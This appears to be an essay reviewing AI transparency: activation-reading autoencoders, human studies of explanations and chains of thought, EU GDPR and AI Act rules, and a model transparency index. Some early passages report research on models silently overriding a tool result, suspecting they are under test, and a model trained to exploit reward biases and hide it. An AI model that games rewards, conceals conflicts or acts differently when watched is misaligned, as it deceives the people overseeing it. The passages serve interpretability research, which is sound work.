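The argument is correct about the reconstruction score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They report that descriptions often contain invented details. For a text on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. General themes and claims that recurred at several positions in a text were more often true. They advise readers to look for these and treat the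 rest as hypotheses.

They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor were communicating in a private code, in which case rewording the descriptions should have destroyed the message. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly.

### Checking a description by other means

The descriptions are most convincing when other evidence confirms them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language, such as Russian, to messages written in English. The other language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, as if the model had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

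In another case, they gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem.

A description's claims about a state that nobody can observe independently are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later study of the method, does not call even an implausible description false. A description of "dogs" when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can prove this from the text alone.

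This matters because one intended use is to discover whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its own words that it might be in a test. Two of 50 transcripts of real programming work (4 per cent) were also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

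No one can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. More realistic prompts generally lowered the measure. Adding an activation pattern taken from a prompt that said the model was being tested raised it, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness, but is useful only for comparing one condition with another. In one evaluation, the model openly mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

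Šekrst and Geld answer that these results prove only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. This explanation fits the pattern taken from a prompt about testing less well, because the prompt stated outright that a test was under way. But finding "test" in the descriptions after adding that pattern to the activations mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect what the researchers added. Knowing that a model distinguishes evaluations from real use is useful to the people who design them, whatever the state should be called, but a claim that the model deliberately behaves well under observation would need more evidence.

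Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate a model from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025), who had trained it to exploit known biases in the system used to reward it, and to conceal this. With natural language autoencoders, the agent could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The researchers could check the agent's answer because Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. As Šekrst and Geld point out, researchers have no known answer to check against for models in commercial use, where people would most want confirmation.

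### Explaining a mechanism to someone else

Even a correct attribution graph doesn't make a model transparent to a person who can't follow it. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data of their graphs of little use until they built an interactive program to explore them. They call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". An explanation passes through a replacement model, a pruned graph, a set of labels, a diagram and finally a paragraph of English before it reaches the reader, and somebody decides what to leave out at each stage.

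Even careful research can be misreported and then misunderstood. Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and that news reports then described them as revealing what models really think, which the technical paper does not claim. They worry that a regulator who had read the reports would treat a description as the model's testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof that the model had done nothing wrong.

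Such an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, so it needs the same kind of test as any other. Someone has to derive a prediction from the version the reader receives, alter the original model to test it, and check the result. For example, if a lender tells an official that a neuron detects missed payments combined with high debt and adds 40 points, she can ask the lender to hold the neuron at 0 and check whether the refused applicant's score falls by 40. She couldn't derive a testable prediction if she were told only that the system "weighs the applicant's whole financial situation".

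Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for descriptions of activations. Researchers would report what identifies an activation separately from what it supposedly does, and label the second part a hypothesis until they had tested it with an intervention. To test it, they would first edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changed. If it did, they could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and compare the model's behaviour with what the claim predicts. They would also publish how often the method makes verifiably false claims, as a minimum estimate of how often its other claims are wrong. This error rate and the separate reporting might be enough for exploratory research, but an audit should include only claims that have passed an intervention test.

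These tests require access to the network's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished autoencoders for several openly available models, so outsiders can test those descriptions. If a developer keeps a model's parameters private, outsiders have to trust the developer's experiments or persuade it to let someone else run them.

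## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by observing what they do with it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reviews 100 articles on such studies and sorts their measures into six groups. Four outcomes matter most here:

- Prediction. The refused applicant can say what the lender's system would decide if her debt were low.
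- Error detection. She notices that the system has counted somebody else's missed payment against her.
- Reliance. A loan officer follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance.
- The feeling of understanding. The applicant believes she knows why the lender refused her.

An explanation can succeed on one of these and fail on another. The false letter about the applicant's income, for example, would make her feel that she understood but lead her to predict wrongly.

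### Showing people how a simple model works

Rudin recommends models that people can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people gain from reading one. In four experiments, 3,800 lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw the weights as well as the predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

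Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's view that a model's size matters as well as its type.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model without weights. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the weight on bathrooms could have worked out why, but they corrected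 this price less than those who didn't see the weights.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices a tenth as high. In the third, participants estimated each price themselves before they learned about the model, and the researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

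Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The visible two-feature model again had no more influence than the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartments, whereas making their own estimates first had forced them to look. So in the last experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but the weights made no significant difference when there was one.

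The harm therefore seems to come from what people pay attention to, and a short warning can prevent it. The experiments used one kind of model and participants who had no reason to study it closely. The researchers used the visible weights to find apartments the model would misprice, so someone looking for faults may benefit from information that distracts a person making a quick estimate.

### Predicting what a chain of thought will do

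A language model's chain of thought looks easier to follow than a list of weights. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain influence later ones. The chains came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solving 15 school arithmetic problems. To find the real influences, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

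Eighty participants with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had this effect, and showed how the model's text would change without it. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

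Participants scored 38 per cent on chains from DeepSeek-R1 but 21 per cent on those from Qwen-3. A score below chance suggests that an intuition led people to the wrong sentence. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates these facts, writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and soon afterwards writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing the "Hmm" sentence makes the model write something else at that point. A reader would naturally connect the sentence about sprint length with the restated facts instead, but removing the restatement has no effect on it, presumably because the problem itself still contains the figures.

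In the same example, the model would probably have multiplied the same numbers whichever sentence it wrote next, so the result is narrower than it sounds. Levy and colleagues regard identifying dependencies between sentences as a necessary condition for understanding how the model uses its text. That is a reasonable standard for an auditor who wants to reconstruct a computation from a chain. But a refused applicant needs to know whether her debt affected the decision, and she could know that without knowing which sentence led to which.

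### Noticing errors in written reasoning

Readers might notice bad reasoning even if they can't reconstruct the computation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 participants one picture, a short description of a social situation, and a chain of thought ending with a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

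| Chain of thought | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of participants noticed contradictions and invented details, but fewer than 40 per cent reported an error in chains with a missing step. Some of those reports may have been false alarms, since 15.5 per cent reported an error in the intact chains. Participants could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step they had to work out what the argument needed. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models.

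Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to report errors. It multiplied the odds of reporting an error by an estimated 0.6, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance to about 38 per cent. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so asking people how much they trusted the system would not have revealed this effect.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny, but noticing an error could also have led people to disagree. Their results do show that readers respond to visible flaws, since trust fell by almost a full point when a chain contradicted itself.

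*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products often hide the intermediate steps, so ordinary users have no established way to inspect them for such errors. The researchers also surveyed nine people they had selected who knew reasoning models well, and eight said that they reviewed the steps sometimes or often. Because all nine were experienced, their answers are weak evidence of what other users do.

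### Relying on right answers and wrong ones

Explanations are supposed to help people decide when to rely on a system. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), using 308 participants and 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half the answers each participant saw were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

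| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a user needs.

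Whether explanations made people more accurate overall depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right 50 per cent of the time, and participants answered about 48 per cent of questions correctly with explanations alone and 53 per cent with sources alone. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 72 per cent correctly with explanations alone, 69 per cent with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about explanations because one used a better system. But somebody who accepted every answer from the better system would score 90 per cent, so higher accuracy with that system is not evidence that people understood anything.

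The sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and provided links, participants who opened one found the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open links. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

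Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped participants reject wrong answers, but the three questions may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers found the contradictions in the generated text and did not assign them at random.

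Kim and colleagues describe this as consistent with earlier research, including Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations made people rely more on AI systems that were wrong. They also cite studies in which even meaningless explanations increased trust. Some earlier results were more favourable. For example, radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with highlighted X-rays.

### Feeling that one understands

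Babic and colleagues predicted that explanations would give doctors a false sense of understanding. Kim and colleagues found something similar in lay participants. Explanations raised participants' rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. Participants also became more confident in their own final answers in both cases. About two-thirds said they were likely to ask a follow-up question when the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28 per cent when it came with an explanation. An explanation can therefore stop people from asking questions that would have exposed an error.

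These ratings concern why an answer was correct, not how the model produced it. Users often confuse the two. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially if the responses listed sources or worked step by step. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. One of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

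Technical knowledge does not always prevent the illusion. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who used interpretability tools such as LIME and SHAP. The charts often gave the data scientists a false sense of security, and they trusted and used the tools in ways the results did not justify.

The length of an explanation also affects how people feel about it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a language model's explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that the model's answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which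 are now old models.

One of their measures is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always tells them apart. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.6, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were correct.

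In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were most confident with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with bare statements, typically nine words long, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

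Statements about certainty were useful if they were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Accurate wording gives users information they need about a system, even though it reveals nothing about how the system works. But it did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that the model might be wrong, but most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer.

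### Why explanations help in some experiments and not others

The radiologists were trained to judge whether a highlighted area looked like a lesion, and could do so by looking at the X-ray in front of them. Kim and colleagues' participants could seldom judge an explanation from what they already knew, and had to open a link and read to check it. Expertise and the effort of checking probably explain much of the difference between these results. They would also explain why Park and colleagues' participants found invented details more easily than missing steps.

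People are also more likely to find an error when they are looking for one than when they want an answer. More than two-thirds of Park and colleagues' participants reported a contradiction when the researchers asked them directly about errors. When Theta contradicted itself, only 30 per cent of participants answered the question correctly, though the materials were different. The warning about unusual apartments worked in much the same way as asking about errors.

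This suggests that an explanation helps most when it directs people to something they can easily check. If a letter says "our records show a missed payment in March", the applicant can compare the claim with her bank statement. She may find a longer letter about her overall financial profile more satisfying, but she can't test it. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that software could detect contradictions in a model's response and highlight them for the user, although they recommend testing such features with people before release.

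### What success with users leaves open

None of these results about reliance and confidence shows that an explanation was faithful. To produce Theta's explanations, Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT both right and wrong answers and asked why each was correct. They said they did not assume that the text described how a model had reached the answer. Steyvers and colleagues requested each explanation separately, after the model had answered, and Park and colleagues edited their explanations.

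Poor results do not show that an explanation was unfaithful either. Participants in the apartment experiments who saw the exact weights the model used still overlooked its worst mistakes. On the mechanistic account, the two-feature model was fully transparent to anyone who had learned its weights and could do the sum. On the human-centred account, it was transparent to participants who needed to predict its output, but less transparent to those who needed to know when to overrule it.

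Prediction tests come closer to testing faithfulness, but their results depend on the cases used. Suppose a researcher gives one group the true statement about the applicant's debt and another the false letter about her income, then asks both to predict the lender's decisions for other applicants. If most of those applicants with high debts also have low incomes, the false letter may produce nearly as many correct predictions as the true statement. To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher needs applicants with high debts and high incomes, or low debts and low incomes, but she can choose such cases only if she already suspects what the false explanation gets wrong.

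Levy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by altering the chains first and then judging readers' answers against the models' behaviour. Their method measures whether people understand what influences a model's text. It needs access to the model as well as participants, so it is more demanding than asking whether an explanation was helpful.

### What people want transparency for

People may want other things from AI more than explanations of its outputs. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups most often said that accuracy and the protection of their personal data mattered to them in these tools. Builders were more likely than users to want to understand how a system works, perhaps because their work requires it.

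Participants rated the importance of 13 forms of transparency and said whether the tool they used provided them. Users, policymakers and builders gave similar average ratings, between 82 and 84 out of 100. But users said that, on average, 47 per cent of the forms were available, compared with 60 per cent for policymakers and 65 per cent for builders. Only 28 per cent of users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with about half of the other two groups.

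These figures measure what people noticed, and a feature that exists may be hard to find. They also leave out everyone who answered "I don't know", as 121 of the 400 did when asked about independent audits. The difference between the groups still matters on the human-centred account.

When asked which features would be most useful for a low-stakes question, all three groups most often chose sources, plain-language explanations and indications of the system's confidence. The experiments suggest that sources and confidence indications help people judge accuracy, provided that the sources are good and the stated confidence matches the system's reliability. There is less support for explanations, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. People's stated preferences are therefore an imperfect guide to which transparency features will help them.

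People's priorities also changed with the task. When the question was low-stakes, 12 per cent of users chose information about what a system should not be used for, compared with 44 per cent when the question concerned their health. Builders who had to choose between models for a product became more interested in features such as evaluations and audits. Developers often publish such information in system cards, documents that describe how a system performs and where it fails. In the survey, 29 per cent of users had heard of system cards or used them, compared with 73 per cent of builders.

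## What the law requires and what companies disclose

People in the European Union (EU) can read the system cards that AI developers publish, and they can also demand some information about AI systems that companies don't publish. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets them ask about automated decisions that affect them. The AI Act requires the companies that build and use AI systems to document and explain them. Legislators and courts have had to decide who should receive details of a system's mechanism and who should receive an explanation.

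### The right to "meaningful information"

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Article 12 requires the organisation's answer to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

This right helps people to use Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble,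 so it was unclear whether anyone had a right to one.

It was also unclear who had to answer an applicant's questions if one firm calculated a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decides how national courts must interpret EU law, ruled on this in 2023. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If the lender bought the applicant's score from an agency, she could therefore ask the agency about the logic behind the score.

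### A telephone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a credit agency has to tell people. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile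 with what had happened to her.

Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which it treated different data alike, such as a range of ages that all earn the same points.

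The expert also wanted the company to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. Someone who holds the mechanistic account would ask for something close to this list. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. Merely sending the person a complex formula or describing every step of the process is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company has to make clear which of the person's data it used and how, even if its system is complex. The court added that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how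 much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such a statement is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues recommended.

If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment of CK differed from the result it had reported to her, the company also had to explain the difference.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires weighing the competing interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

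The ruling draws on both accounts of transparency. The person must be able to understand the explanation, and it must describe what the company really did, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation breaks the law. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. The CJEU answered that she could check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but it did not require the company to give her the means to check its account of the logic.

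### What the refused applicant could demand

If the lender's system refuses the applicant without human involvement, a letter like this would probably be enough under the ruling: "Our records show a missed payment and high debt. Together they gave you a score of 80, and we refuse anyone who scores 50 or more. You would have scored 30 if your debt had been low, or 20 if you had not missed the payment." She would learn which data the lender used and how changes to them would have altered the result.

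She could not demand the formula, but nothing in the ruling prevents the lender from including it in an explanation. The CJEU objected to complex formulas given in place of an explanation, and this one has only four terms. The false letter about her income would be unlawful. A letter that said only that her missed payment and her debt counted equally would resemble the one CK received. It would also be hard to defend as true, since the formula gives them equal effect only in the 40 points it assigns to them jointly.

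A letter that truthfully mentioned only the borrower's missed payment, which she cannot undo, is a harder case. The CJEU wanted people to understand which of their data a company had used, so the lender would at least have to mention that it used her debt. The court did not say whether an explanation must include every useful counterfactual.

The ruling is also difficult to apply to a neural network. A lender that uses one can rerun it with different data and report the results truthfully. But if the lender's engineers don't know how the network combines thousands of details, they can only describe the principles it applied through an approximation, such as a surrogate model. An unfaithful surrogate would probably not satisfy the words "actually applied", but the CJEU did not discuss how accurate an approximation would have to be.

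### Different information for different people under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides different information to different recipients. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or model, from deployers, who use a system in their work. If the lender bought its scoring system from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the lender the deployer.

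| Recipient | Information | Who supplies it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Article 13) | Instructions for using a high-risk system | Provider | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Authorities (Article 11) | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Authorities, on request (Article 53) | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
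| Firms that build on the model (Article 53) | The model's capabilities and limits | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| The public (Article 53) | Summary of the model's training content | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Affected person (Article 86) | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026, but possibly later in practice |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight, among other things. This standard is human-centred, but it serves the people who use the system, such as loan officers, rather than the people it assesses, such as loan applicants.

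The technical documentation for authorities comes closer to the mechanistic account because it must describe a system's general logic, design choices, data and testing. Separate documentation for general-purpose models, such as large language models, covers their training and evaluation. A provider can describe all of this accurately without knowing what mechanism the training produced.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, but only if EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so Article 86 would be useful to an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision after considering the score. It would entitle her to know what part the score played and what else counted, but not to see the formula or the technical documentation.

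The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would supervise and certify systems. The duties for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

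The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply, because the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, postpones only certain sections on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, so the applicant may have to wait until then to use Article 86.

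### Whether explanation has replaced disclosure

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that European legislators have changed what transparency means. They wrote about a draft of the AI Act, but their objection also applies to the explanations that Article 86 now requires.

They distinguish a logic of disclosure from a logic of communication. Under the first, people get access to the thing itself, such as the minutes of a meeting or a data set. Under the second, somebody who controls the information describes it to them while the thing itself stays hidden. Explanations of black-box systems belong to the second. The provider chooses what to reveal and how to present it, and no one outside can check whether the account is accurate. If regulators accept such accounts as transparency, they have less reason to open the black box, and the secrecy around it comes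 to seem legitimate.

Busuioc and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to illustrate the harm that opacity can do. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some of the families they wrongly accused went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". A good explanation might have helped one family contest its own case, but not discover that the system treated a whole group worse.

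Busuioc and colleagues expect journalists, lawyers, academics and campaign groups, rather than every citizen, to examine raw data and raise the alarm on other people's behalf. They see disclosure as a first step towards accountability, and if nobody follows it up, they blame the institutions that should have done so.

CK's experience supports the concern about unchecked accounts. The operator had refused her for poor credit, but the information she received suggested her credit was good. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a company in a dispute with a customer has an interest in explaining as little as possible. The ruling partly answers this objection, since the company must describe what it actually did, and data protection authorities can demand all the information they need to investigate. However,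 somebody has to complain first, and few people would go through several courts over a €10 contract.

There is still a good case for explanations. Most applicants could do nothing with the parameters of a neural network, and Ananny and Crawford's criticism of transparency ideals applies to any law that would give people only parameters. Busuioc and colleagues concede that raw information can be less accessible. Their comparison with minutes and transcripts is also imperfect, because a citizen who obtains the minutes can read them, whereas someone has to interpret a network before anybody learns how it works. The public will therefore always hear somebody's account of a network. Regulators can ensure that people other than the provider are able to produce such accounts or test the provider's own.

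Confidentiality matters to people as well as companies. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK would have contained other customers' credit assessments. Borrowers who know a lender's formula may also be able to manipulate it. Under the CJEU's solution, an authority or court sees the disputed information, which protects these interests and still lets someone independent check the explanation. Busuioc and colleagues distrust such arrangements because they divide people into insiders and outsiders, and leave journalists and the public unable to tell if the insiders miss something. The CJEU's solution is better suited to resolving a dispute about one score than to finding discrimination across thousands, unless the authority also investigates on its own initiative.

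### What companies publish

Companies also disclose information that no law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers revealed about their main general-purpose models. It was the third edition, after those of 2023 and 2024.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Its researchers asked companies to report on all of them. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with the help of an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by an average of almost 10 points.

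The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average varied between the three groups of indicators:

| Subject of the indicators | Points available | Average score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model and its release, including capabilities and risks | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
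| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Midjourney and Mistral scored nothing in the first group. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for basic information about the model itself, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

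The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers had replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the fall doesn't mean that companies disclosed 30 per cent less. Some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. For some indicators, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. One company that declined to take part said its staff were too busy.

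Publishing a model's weights earns one point, and companies that publish them score higher on average. But three of the most influential companies that do so, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Someone who downloads one of their models can run experiments on it but may not know what data it was trained on.

The index measures disclosure. Some indicators, including those on architecture, training objectives and weights, concern information that would help someone understand the mechanism. Others concern what particular people need, such as notice to users that a company trains models on their data. None measures whether anyone has understood the information, or whether researchers know how the model turns an input into an output. A company could therefore get full marks for a model that is opaque on both the human-centred and the mechanistic accounts.

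No indicator requires companies to explain individual outputs either. The closest one awards a point if users can see the model's intermediate tokens, including its chain of thought, whether or not these faithfully reflect how the model reached its output. The index better addresses Busuioc and colleagues' concern about outside checks, because several indicators cover whether other people can reproduce a company's evaluations, examine its data or test its model before release.

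It is too early to judge from these scores whether the AI Act has made developers more open. The companies and researchers chose the models in May 2025, three months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. The Act also requires developers to give much of their documentation to authorities or firms that build on their models, rather than to the public. Wan and colleagues count only what the public can see, so a developer could comply fully with the Act and still get a low score.
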